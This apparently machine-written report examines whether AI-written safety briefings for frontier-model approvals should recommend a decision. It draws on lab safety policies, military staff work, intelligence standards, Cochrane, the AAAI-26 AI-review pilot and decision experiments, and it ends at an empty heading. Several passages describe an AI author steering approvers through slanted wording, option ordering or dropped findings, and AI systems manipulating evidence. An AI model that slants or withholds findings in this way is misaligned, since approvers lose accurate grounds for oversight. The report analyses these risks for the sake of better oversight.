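# Should AI-written safety briefings recommend an approval decision?

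## What is being approved, and what the AI-written briefing contains

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Many of the companies that build them have published rules on when they may continue training or release such a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Under these policies, staff collect evidence before certain steps on what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold up. The approver, a person or body with the necessary authority, then allows the step or halts it.

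A full written argument for the safety of one AI system "could easily be hundreds of pages long", according to Anthropic's alignment researchers, and approvers tend to be executives with other work to do. They often read a briefing instead, a short document used in place of the full evidence. If an AI system writes that briefing, someone has to decide whether it should only present the evidence or also recommend going ahead or stopping. No experiment seems to have tested this choice on real approvals of AI systems. Most of the relevant evidence comes from aviation, medicine, courts and laboratory tasks, and it applies only partly to AI approvals.

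In this report, a finding is a statement about the system or its risk, such as a test result or a probability of harm, that names no action. A recommendation names the action: proceed, proceed with conditions, or halt. An evidence-only briefing gives findings and their limits but no recommendation. An override is a decision by the approver that goes against a recommendation.

### The steps that need approval

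A model can do damage before its public release, which is the most obvious step to approve. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. According to the document, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research. Once its staff use a model, the company tests the model's alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) and monitors its behaviour closely. Misuse by outsiders becomes a main concern at external deployment.

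Approval of continued training has recently become much more prominent. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and was running smaller-scale training and evaluations to get it. By late September OpenAI had made this a general position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

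A training decision is hard to brief someone on because the finished model does not exist yet. Part of the evidence has to come from earlier versions or smaller runs, and the approver must judge how well it applies to the finished model. For a release decision, people can test the model itself. Release also covers a range of options. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that deployment has many types and degrees, and counts both opening a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks as deployment. An approver can therefore often allow release to certain users only.

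### Who prepares, who recommends, who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, effective from July 8, assigns internal human subject-matter experts to assess the risks and write a Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders too, then comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about any deployment or development plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, are informed afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's systems add comparatively little to dangers that other developers'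 systems already create.

Nobody in that sequence has the job of recommending a decision. Under the 2024 version, staff compiled a Capability Report that "advances recommendations on deployment decisions", in the words quoted by *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The approvers still get more than evidence under the newer procedure, because a Risk Report must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. A chief executive who reads that they do can easily infer that the drafters favor approval.

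(Anthropic's outside reviewers have a narrower brief. The company asks them whether the report contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how to reduce the risks further. It does not ask them for a verdict on release.)

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every release. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. A particular decision may therefore be based on a general report that is some months old, a new analysis of one model, or both. This makes a good summary more useful to the approver.

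OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the roles more sharply. The evidence goes into two documents. A Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and any observations that affect how to read them. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, the remaining risk and the notable limitations of the information. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

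When the group reviews safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other deployment conditions or stronger protections. These options do not include simply recommending against deployment, and the group commits to keeping its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. The framework is stricter about models that reach the Critical level, which means they create qualitatively new routes to severe harm. Development of such a model must stop until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the standard for that level.

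The Safety Advisory Group still appears to have this role on paper, but OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which defines the role, and the new version could change it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company announced the rewrite in August, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later it was still applying the old framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, names Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The April 2025 text seems to be the latest full public version, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* briefly describes the same division of roles, with the group's guidance going to leadership "for final decisions".

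It is less certain who assembles OpenAI's evidence. The framework does not name an author for the Capabilities Report. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team and moved senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Outsiders now supply some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company agreed in November to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems, and that METR would look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

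At Google DeepMind, the central document is a safety case, and the approver is some kind of committee or board. Google DeepMind (2025) said in February 2025 that its staff develop safeguards and write the safety case, which "the appropriate corporate governance body" reviews. A model goes into general release only if that body approves. The announcement does not describe anyone between the drafters and the approver who recommends a decision. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) followed in September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it extended the reviews to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability thresholds. Version 3.1 adds a governance section, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, so the roles described in 2025 may have changed.

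### An argument for a conclusion

A briefing will often summarise a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A typical case starts from a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Anthropic's researchers would like the top-level claim to be a limit on the probability of catastrophe, which a reader can check. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation will be hard because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

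A safety case is an argument for one side. "The risk is acceptably low" is a finding in the sense defined above, since it names no action, but people write it only to get the system approved. If an AI system faithfully condenses 300 pages of argument for safety into a one-page briefing, that page will still be one-sided, and deleting a closing "proceed" does little to change that. An even-handed briefing would also need evidence and arguments that the system is risky. Anthropic's policy promises some of this material by committing the company to significant effort in "investigating (for example, via capability evaluations) the case for risk".

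### How much AI already writes

No AI laboratory is known to have published an approval recommendation written by an AI. Laboratories have not disclosed how much AI contributes to the drafts behind their published safety reports. Anthropic's policy names internal experts as the drafters, but the stated procedure does not rule out their using a chatbot.

The same policy does anticipate that AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment once models can automate AI research. One of Anthropic's plans for that stage is to keep logs of all critical development activities and "use AI to analyze them" for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Noteworthy findings would then go into the Risk Reports. Because AI systems could have manipulated key evidence, the policy asks for very high evidentiary standards. This concern applies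 whether or not a briefing recommends a decision, since the approver may still be reading findings that an AI selected.

The nearest documented practice comes from product reviews. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and societal risk. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, along with requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for novel and complex ones. These reviews cover changes to apps, which are very different from training a frontier model. The AI system also does more than recommend, since in routine cases it makes the decision without a separate human approver.

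### Five endings for one decision

An invented case makes the alternatives easier to compare. A company wants to release a new model to its customers. The model passed 46 of 48 safety tests, and nobody has been able to explain why it failed the other two. An AI system writes the briefing. The approver reads it and estimates a 7% chance that the release will cause serious harm.

The body of the briefing can stay the same while its last lines take any of these forms:

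| Ending | Last lines of the briefing |
|---|---|
| Findings only | "The model passed 46 of 48 safety tests. It failed two. The cause of both failures is unknown, so there is no basis for estimating how often they would recur in use." |
| Findings compared with a preset threshold | "The release standard permits no unexplained failures. The model has two. It does not meet the standard." |
| Options with arguments for each | "Release now: 46 passes support this, and customers get the model on time. Release to 500 customers under monitoring: this limits the harm if a failure recurs, and may reveal the cause. Hold until the cause is known: this avoids exposing customers to an unexplained fault." |
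| A recommendation | "Recommendation: proceed. The 46 passes outweigh the two failures." |
| A default | "The release goes ahead at 17:00 on Friday unless the approver objects before then." |

The 7% appears in none of them. It is the approver's own estimate and can't be calculated from the test results. Two failures in 48 tests is a failure rate of about 4%, but a test failure is not the same event as serious harm to the public. To decide, the approver also needs a risk threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which they will still proceed. This approver would release the model if their threshold were 10%, but stop it if it were 5%. A findings-only ending leaves both the estimate and the threshold to the approver, while the other endings can supply or subtly shift one or both.

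The second ending can effectively be a decision, even though it looks as neutral as the first. If company rules bar the release of a model that misses the standard, then "does not meet the standard" means a halt. OpenAI's Critical threshold works like this, with the consequence written down beforehand. The verdict then belongs mainly to the people who set the rule. If they had required 45 passes out of 48 and said nothing about explanations, the same results would have cleared the model. This holds only if the comparison is a matter of fact, and often it isn't. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was finding it harder to rule out one of its capability thresholds with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". An AI that writes "threshold not crossed" in such a case has made a judgement call and presented it as a fact.

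A default settles the decision when the approver does nothing, and it can either block or allow a release. Google DeepMind's rule for general release keeps a model unreleased until the governance body approves it. Under the Friday deadline in the table, the model is released unless the approver acts, so a briefing with that line could lead to a release even if its AI author never argued for one.

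### What can go wrong on the reader's side

Anchoring occurs when a first value or verdict pulls later judgement towards it, even though it deserves little weight. If the briefing had opened with an AI estimate of 2%, an approver who would have reached 7% unaided might settle at 4% and feel they had made a large correction. Opening with "proceed" could influence the approver in the same way.

Automation bias means relying on what an automated aid reports, or doesn't report, instead of checking other available evidence. Here the approver could open the logs of the two failed tests. Skipping the logs is automation bias whether the approver does so because the AI recommended release or because it raised no alarm. Leaving out the recommendation therefore removes only the first of these reasons.

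Rubber-stamping is approving a recommendation without making a judgement that could have come out differently. From outside, it is easy to confuse with agreement. One approver may think hard about twenty sound recommendations and approve them all, while another may sign all twenty unread, and their approval records would look the same. The approvers differ in how they would have handled a bad recommendation, which those records alone don't show.

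### Verdicts without a recommendation

An author who may not recommend can still steer. Here is a findings-only ending for the invented case:

> "The model performed strongly, passing 46 of 48 safety tests (96%). Only two isolated failures remain under investigation."

And here is another:

> "Two safety tests failed, and after investigation nobody can explain either failure. The model passed the other 46."

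Neither version recommends an action, and both give the same counts, but the first reads like a release announcement and the second like a warning. This is partly because each opens with the fact that suits its tone. Word choice has a larger effect. "Only" makes the failures seem less important, "isolated" implies that they are unconnected, which nobody knows because the cause is unknown, and "remain under investigation" suggests that an answer is coming. The percentage appears for the passes but not for the failures. A heading such as "Release readiness summary" would bias the briefing toward approval before the first sentence.

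When a briefing ends with options, the author can influence the decision more subtly, without stating a preference. In the table above, two of the three options are forms of release, and the limited release is in the middle, where it will appeal to readers who favour compromise. The hold comes last, and its only listed benefit is avoiding a harm, whereas each release offers a gain, either on-time delivery or a chance of learning the cause. The author could as easily have listed one form of release and two kinds of hold, such as a two-week pause and an indefinite one.

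A rule against recommendations therefore affects little beyond the last line of a briefing. An easy check is to ask colleagues with no stake in the decision which outcome the briefing seems to favour. If they all say "release", that may only be because the evidence favours release, so they also need to read a second briefing, written from the same evidence by someone told to argue for a halt. If the two briefings leave them with very different impressions, much of the difference comes from the wording rather than the evidence.

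## The case for and against a recommendation, and what other institutions do

An AI author that is not allowed to make recommendations can still steer the approver through word choice and layout. People who favour recommendations see this as a reason for the AI to state its verdict openly. Their opponents think an explicit "proceed" goes much further than slanted wording, because it answers a question that only the approver has the authority to answer. Several professions have faced the same choice with human advisers and have adopted opposite rules.

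### Why an author should recommend

An approver may have forty minutes for a decision whose safety case runs to 300 pages. If the briefing gives only findings, the approver has to weigh them in the time left after reading it, with far less material than the author had. Testing a recommendation is usually quicker than working out an answer alone.

A recommendation can also reflect evidence the author has read but can't fit on a page. In the invented case, an AI that went through the logs of all 48 tests may have noticed that both failures came late in long sessions, that several passes were near misses, and that the testers never finished one related test. Each of these may be too minor to include separately, but together they could be enough to persuade a careful reader to favour a halt.

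A stated verdict is also easier to attack. If the briefing ends with "proceed, because the 46 passes outweigh the two failures", a colleague can object that passes on easy tests don't outweigh an unexplained failure on a hard one. An author who instead writes "only two isolated failures" is also arguing for release, but without stating a claim the colleague can dispute.

Finally, requiring a recommendation makes it harder to leave contradictions unresolved. One paragraph of a briefing may report that monitoring catches most misuse, and another that testers got past the monitoring with little effort. An evidence-only briefing can include both findings without reconciling them, but an author who must choose between release and halt has to find out whether the testers faced the same monitoring that customers will.

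This last benefit is less certain with an AI author. A language model can write a confident recommendation even if the rest of the briefing doesn't support it. The approver would have to check that the stated reasons lead from the findings to the recommendation, which uses up some of the time the recommendation was supposed to save.

### Why an author should not

The most serious objection to a recommendation is that it contains a judgement about acceptable risk. Releasing a model is better on average than not releasing it if (1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B / (B + H), where p is the probability of serious harm, B is the benefit of a safe release and H is the loss from a harmful one. Suppose the approver and the AI agree that p is 7%. Someone who thinks the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit has a risk threshold of 10% and releases the model, while someone who thinks it would be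 nineteen times as large has a threshold of 5% and stops it. More testing wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

An AI that writes "proceed" has in effect picked a ratio of H to B. The ratio may come from its training or its instructions, or it may be arbitrary, and the approver may never learn which. Medicine has the same difficulty. According to *GRADE guidelines 15 going from evidence to recommendation*, part of a series on a widely used system for rating medical evidence, people who value outcomes differently can have "different thresholds of acceptability".

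The objection is weaker if the approver wrote down a threshold beforehand and the AI only applies it. Even then, someone has to estimate the 7%, and a briefing that gives only the verdict doesn't show how close the estimate was to the threshold.

A single recommendation can also narrow the options that anyone considers. Once the briefing says "proceed", the meeting is about whether to proceed, and a release to 500 customers under monitoring may never come up. Agreement also becomes the easiest course. It takes a signature, whereas an approver who overrides has to explain why they know better than an author that read everything. (Experimenters have tried to measure how strongly this affects decisions.)

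Better procedures can deal with much of this. The AI can list the options it rejected, and the company can require written reasons from approvers who agree with the recommendation as well as from those who override it. The threshold for acceptable risk is harder to deal with because it is a choice, not a finding, however carefully the briefing is drafted. Someone with the authority to accept the risk has to make that choice.

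### Advisers who must bring an answer

In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, a memorandum published in the *Army and Navy Journal* in January 1942, Colonel Archer J. Lerch told staff officers to study a problem until they had "a single proposed action", the best of all those they had considered. "Your chief merely approves or disapproves," he wrote (Lerch, 1942). Military and civilian organisations have reproduced the memorandum many times since. U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command has taught the same idea in its training material *Staff Writing*, which describes staff members giving senior decision makers recommendations "that when approved become decisions".

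Lerch noticed that officers were most likely to bring the chief a problem in pieces when the problem was difficult. He wanted them to work out the details with other staff officers and not involve the chief until the paper was finished. He accepted that this might make more work for the staff, but he thought it gave the chief more freedom. Before handing over the paper, the officer had to ask himself whether, as chief, he would sign it and stake his professional reputation on it being right.

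That final test matters a good deal. An officer who keeps bringing bad papers gets a bad reputation and may well have to face the same chief next month. An AI author has no reputation to lose in this sense. The company can retrain or replace a model that gives bad advice, but that prospect may not make the model check its work as a worried officer would. A company could recover part of the effect by having an employee read the underlying evidence and sign the AI's recommendation as their own, but this would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

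Other parts of the memorandum are poorly suited to safety approvals. Lerch wanted most papers to arrive without comment, so that the chief could adopt the officer's views "by simply signing his name". He trusted the chief to recognise a proper result and to ask for an explanation if he wanted one. An approver who handled a frontier model release this way would be close to rubber-stamping it, since a flawed release and a sound one can look the same in a one-page paper.

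Lerch's approach also has critics among military writers. From the Green Notebook's *What Are My Options?* (2024) gives the example of a commander who will accept almost no risk in "fires and effects" (artillery and similar support), because the rest of the operation depends on it, but more risk in the manoeuvre that follows. Staff who present a single plan as the "solution" cut short the conversation in which they would have learned this, so the article recommends bringing several options. A person deciding whether to approve an AI model can easily be in the same position as that commander. They may tolerate some risk that the model embarrasses the company but almost none that it helps with a cyberattack, and a bare recommendation to "proceed" doesn't distinguish between the two.

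Army staff work also has room for open dissent. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, a veteran of the Army Chief of Staff's office describes how it handled a disputed paper about the selection of commanders for engineer districts. The head of personnel sent the paper up, noting that the Chief of Engineers wanted the change and that he himself did not concur. An officer who tracked such papers saw the disagreement and advised the Chief of Staff to call both men in, hear them and decide. (The veteran supposes, rather than remembers, that this particular paper took that route.)

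In that account, the written advice to the Chief of Staff was to hold a meeting, and both men at the meeting represented their departments. A company could imitate this by telling a second AI to argue against the first, but the two may well miss the same flaw if they are copies of one model or different models with similar training. Human teams with conflicting duties, such as a security team and a product team, would come closer to the Army's arrangement. The AI could still draft the paper they disagree about.

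British civil servants also generally make recommendations. A submission, the standard paper that asks a minister for a decision, usually names the option officials prefer and sets out alternatives. The Civil Service Code requires officials to base advice on evidence and to present the options and facts accurately. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision and can get a second opinion from personally chosen political advisers. An AI could easily copy the format of a submission, but the company would need to get a second opinion from another source.

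### Analysts who stop at a judgement

US intelligence agencies do not make policy recommendations. Their analysts work under *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The directive prohibits analysts from slanting an assessment to promote any "particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". This is broader than a ban on a closing recommendation because it also covers steering by word choice.

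The analysts have to commit themselves all the same. The directive requires a clear main message at the start and consistency throughout, and analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". They also have to explain what makes them uncertain, assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds. An analyst who agreed with the approver's 7% in the invented case might write:

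> "Serious harm from this release is very unlikely. The estimate is uncertain mainly because nobody can explain the two failures. If either recurred under monitoring, the estimate would rise."

This passage is only a finding, but its author had to reconcile the evidence to write it. That greatly weakens the argument that only a recommendation makes an author resolve contradictions. Requiring an overall judgement can also make the author resolve them, while leaving the risk threshold to the approver.

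The directive's vocabulary would need some adjustment, though. It defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%. An approver with a threshold of 10% would release the model at 5% and stop it at 20%, so the briefing should also give the number. The directive also bars analysts from combining a confidence level, such as "high confidence", with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, and briefings can adopt this rule unchanged. Readers could otherwise mistake how sure the author is for how probable the harm is.

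Intelligence analysts can avoid recommending policy because other officials, in the policy departments and the White House, have that job. Each agency reviews its analytic products against the standards and reports the results every year. An independent ombuds handles complaints about bias or political pressure, and analysts can approach the office in confidence, normally after trying their own agency's procedures. ODNI also requires that customers hear about significant differences in judgement, for instance between two agencies.

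A company could review its AI briefings in the same way, by taking a sample each quarter, having experts read the full evidence, and grading the briefings against written standards. The complaints procedure is harder to copy. A human analyst may report a manager who tells them to soften a judgement, but the company can't count on an AI to report the same request when it appears in its instructions. Someone outside the team that wants the release should therefore be able to read those instructions.

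The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The panel can report how far emissions would have to fall to keep warming to 1.5°C without telling governments to aim for 1.5°C. Governments agreed on their own temperature goals in the Paris Agreement of 2015. An AI could write a similar conditional finding, such as "If the company accepts at most a 5% chance of serious harm, an estimate of 7% rules out release." Such a finding is useful only if someone has chosen the 5% limit or is about to.

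### Cochrane and the panels that follow it

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has the most explicit rule. In its handbook, it tells authors to make the implications for practice as practical and unambiguous as possible. But Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting the review* that recommendations on how to use a treatment "should not be given in Cochrane reviews", because they may not suit every reader's setting and circumstances. Authors may instead point out factors likely to matter to a decision, such as the relative value of benefits and harms, patients at different levels of risk, or the resources needed.

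That reason applies less well to AI approvals than it first seems to. Clinicians, patients and officials around the world read a Cochrane review, and its authors can't know all their circumstances. A safety briefing may have a single reader, who is deciding about one model at one company. The AI could have details of the planned safeguards, the customers and the release date. It may still lack information about how much risk the approver is willing to accept, but it could get that from the approver.

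Cochrane authors can also stop short of recommending because someone else usually makes the recommendation or decision. The GRADE paper on thresholds quotes the phrase "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions", meaning that evidence summaries should ideally be much the same everywhere, while decisions vary. Panels that write clinical guidelines use the evidence to recommend treatments, and GRADE encourages them to do so wherever possible because people consult guidelines for guidance. Making a recommendation takes considerable extra work. *From systematic review to systematically-derived recommendation*, a conference abstract by guideline developers and users, lists steps that include the selection of a panel, its values and preferences, and deliberation on the evidence.

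What an evidence-only AI briefing lacks depends on who else is involved in the approval process. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could fill the role of the guideline panel. Anthropic has no equivalent, so its two approvers would have to do the panel's work themselves. If they don't have time, they may treat whatever the AI's findings imply as the recommendation.

(Some of Cochrane's smaller rules would improve an AI briefing whether or not it recommends. Cumpston and colleagues warn authors not to confuse "no evidence of an effect" with "evidence of no effect". A safety briefing can make the equivalent mistake by treating a test that found no danger as proof that there is none. They also tell authors to avoid accidental vote counting, as in "the majority of studies found a positive effect". "The model passed 46 of 48 tests" invites a similar error if the tests differ in importance.)

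### An AI reviewer without a vote

All the rules described so far were written for people. The closest large example with an AI author comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). For its major research conference in 2026, AAAI-26, it added one AI-written review to every paper that entered full review. AAAI (2025) announced that the AI would give no numerical ratings and that AI-written text would not lead to automated decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and that the basic instruction to the model ruled them out.

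AAAI gave two reasons for omitting ratings from the AI reviews in its pilot. Its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says the AI review is "intended to be a factual review", subjective judgements remain with human reviewers, and decisions "rest solely on humans". In its instructions to reviewers, AAAI calls the omission "an experiment for the pilot program". But no paper received an AI review with a score for comparison, so the pilot can't show what effect a score would have had.

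The decision-makers did get recommendations from humans. In the first phase, each paper had at least two human reviews with ratings and recommendations. A senior committee member read them together with the AI review and recommended whether the paper should go on to the second phase. Reviewers saw the AI review only after writing their own, so they couldn't copy its opinion into their first drafts. This rule was workable mostly because of the human reviews and the order of the process, so an approver who receives a single AI briefing and no human reviews is in a very different position.

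The pilot succeeded operationally. The system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under a dollar each. Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, about 2,000 on AI reviews and the rest on human reviews. Of those who judged the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews on a five-point scale for identifying technical errors, but also thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. People chose whether to respond, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

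Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed that it had. This is weak evidence that a review without a verdict leaves human judgement intact, because about nine in ten of the responses came from ordinary reviewers, who had already written their own reviews when they received the AI review and the survey. Some were answering about papers that the committee had just rejected. The result is little guide to how the AI review affected the senior members who read it before making their recommendations, and no guide to how they would have reacted to a score.

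The written comments are more directly relevant to whether this AI should have made a recommendation, and their most common complaint was that it judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. A reviewer that finds errors but can't tell which ones matter is still useful for finding them, but its verdicts are risky to rely on, so leaving out the recommendation seems sensible for that system. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and the result may not hold for them.

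Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that an AI had inserted into published papers. The finished reviews caught 64% of them, against 43% for reviews that the model wrote from a single prompt. The system checked for one kind of problem at each stage, then compiled the results into one review. The stage that checked significance caught 53% of the inserted errors of that kind, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%, because the system dropped some while compiling the review. The same could happen when an AI condenses its notes on a safety case into a briefing, and the approver wouldn't know unless someone compared the briefing with the notes.

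## What experiments show about accuracy, speed and checking

Unlike the AAAI-26 pilot, laboratory experiments can show how a recommendation affects its readers, because researchers give it to some participants and withhold it from others. The participants picked vehicles for imaginary missions, solved word puzzles or guessed strangers' incomes, and most spent less than a minute on each decision. Someone approving an AI model has more time and far more at stake, so the results are more useful for knowing which effects to look for than for predicting their size.

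### The same information with and without a recommendation

The experiment in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to adding or deleting the last line of a briefing. In it, 142 students picked the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. The choice depended on arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of these factors changed from mission to mission, and local conditions such as traffic altered the scores. A computer recommended a vehicle in one half of the experiment but not in the other. About two thirds of the students also saw charts of the computer's calculations in both halves.

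The students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. Their correct decisions took 16.1 seconds with one and 17.4 without. The computer's advice improved the students' accuracy even though it was right 82.5% of the time, less often than the students were on their own. Presumably they and the computer tended to make different mistakes.

Students with charts were slightly worse at checking the computer's information when they also got recommendations. After each mission, they had to say whether the information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them, a tiny but statistically significant difference. The effect on an approver may be larger, because the students knew the question was coming and learned after every mission whether they had answered correctly. An approver who skips the logs behind a briefing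 may never find out that the briefing was wrong.

The charts significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with them. Gegoff and colleagues had predicted that the extra information would help more when people had to decide unaided. But a direct test found no significant difference in how much the charts helped with and without a recommendation, so the result is weak grounds for ruling out briefings that give only evidence.

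The task also favoured recommendations because every mission stated exactly how important speed, detectability and fuel were. The computer could therefore work out the best vehicle without deciding how much each one mattered. An AI that recommends releasing a model has to make that judgement itself or get it from somebody.

### When the advice is wrong

In an experiment that Sarter and Schroeder published in 2001, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches on which they ran into icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's state, which roughly corresponds to an evidence-only briefing, and nine had a display of commands, which roughly corresponds to a recommendation.

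Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle icing. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than pilots with no aid, and wrong commands hurt performance more than wrong information about the aircraft's state. The harm was also greater in unfamiliar icing conditions. This is worrying for approvals of frontier models, because each new model is unfamiliar in some way.

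The study had only nine pilots per group, and they had to act while flying. The extra harm from commands may shrink when a person has an afternoon to check the advice. The harm from wrong state information seems more likely to carry over to approval decisions, because extra time doesn't help an approver who has no other source of facts. An evidence-only briefing with a false finding can still lead to a bad release.

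Pilots had more time in the experiment reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). Thirty airline pilots used a computer to reroute simulated flights that faced bad weather. Ten sketched routes on a map while the computer filled in fuel use and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route unprompted as soon as it detected a problem.

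In the third of four cases, the computer's suggestion was poor because the software treated the weather forecast as certain. The researchers included this case to see whether pilots given an automatic suggestion would fail to use their own knowledge of how unreliable forecasts are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one of the three designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With ten pilots per design, a fourfold difference between two designs has to be 4 against 1 or 8 against 2, and 4 against 1 could easily be chance.

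The flaw in the software is more instructive than the number, because an AI writing a briefing could make a similar mistake by treating test results as certain to hold once customers use the model. Neither the recommendation nor the findings above it would then mention the uncertainty, so the approver would have to remember it without help.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two approvers can be about equally accurate and still make very different mistakes. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, describes the difference with two numbers. Let H be the share of flawed releases that an approver halts, and F the share of sound releases that the approver also halts. Then:

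d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the approver tells flawed releases from sound ones, regardless of any bias toward approving or halting. The criterion, c, is how much evidence they demand before halting. A value of zero means they have no bias, and a positive value means they are reluctant to halt.

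Suppose one approver halts 80 of 100 flawed releases and 20 of 100 sound ones. That gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. A colleague who halts 63 flawed releases and 9 sound ones has about the same d′, but a c of 0.5. Their accuracy is similar, at 80% and 77%, but the colleague lets through 37 flawed releases, compared with 20 for the first approver.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare recommendations with evidence alone. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group had no AI help, one received only a recommendation, and one could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The other two received a recommendation, one with an explanation and one with a way to explore alternatives. The advice came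 from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time.

Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. In this task, a high c means reluctance to say that the theme is present. People without AI help had a c of 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. In both groups that received a recommendation, c also fell between the first ten puzzles and the second ten. Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias" and warn that recommendations make people settle for weaker evidence.

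It's doubtful that the shift did any harm here, because a c of 1.16 is extremely cautious. If d′ were 1 (an assumption for the sake of calculation), people with that criterion would spot only 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly report 5% of those that were absent. Lowering c by 0.19 changes these figures to 32% and 7%. With equal numbers of both kinds of puzzle, accuracy would rise from 60% to 62%. The shift would be harmful only if a false report were about three times as bad as a missed theme. That could well be true when a forensic analyst names a suspect, which is the example Benk and Miller start from, but it isn't true of a word puzzle. (The 1.16 is also the intercept of a statistical model, so a typical participant's criterion may have been somewhat different.)

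The shift also has a less worrying possible explanation. If GPT-4 answered "present" more often than these cautious people did, anyone who sometimes followed it would have a lower c, even if they required as much evidence as before when judging for themselves.

For approvals, the shift is probably in whichever direction the AI tends to recommend. An AI that tends to recommend "proceed", for example, would make approvers slower to halt. A company can measure this tendency by having its AI write briefings about past models whose flaws are now known.

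### Experts and lay participants

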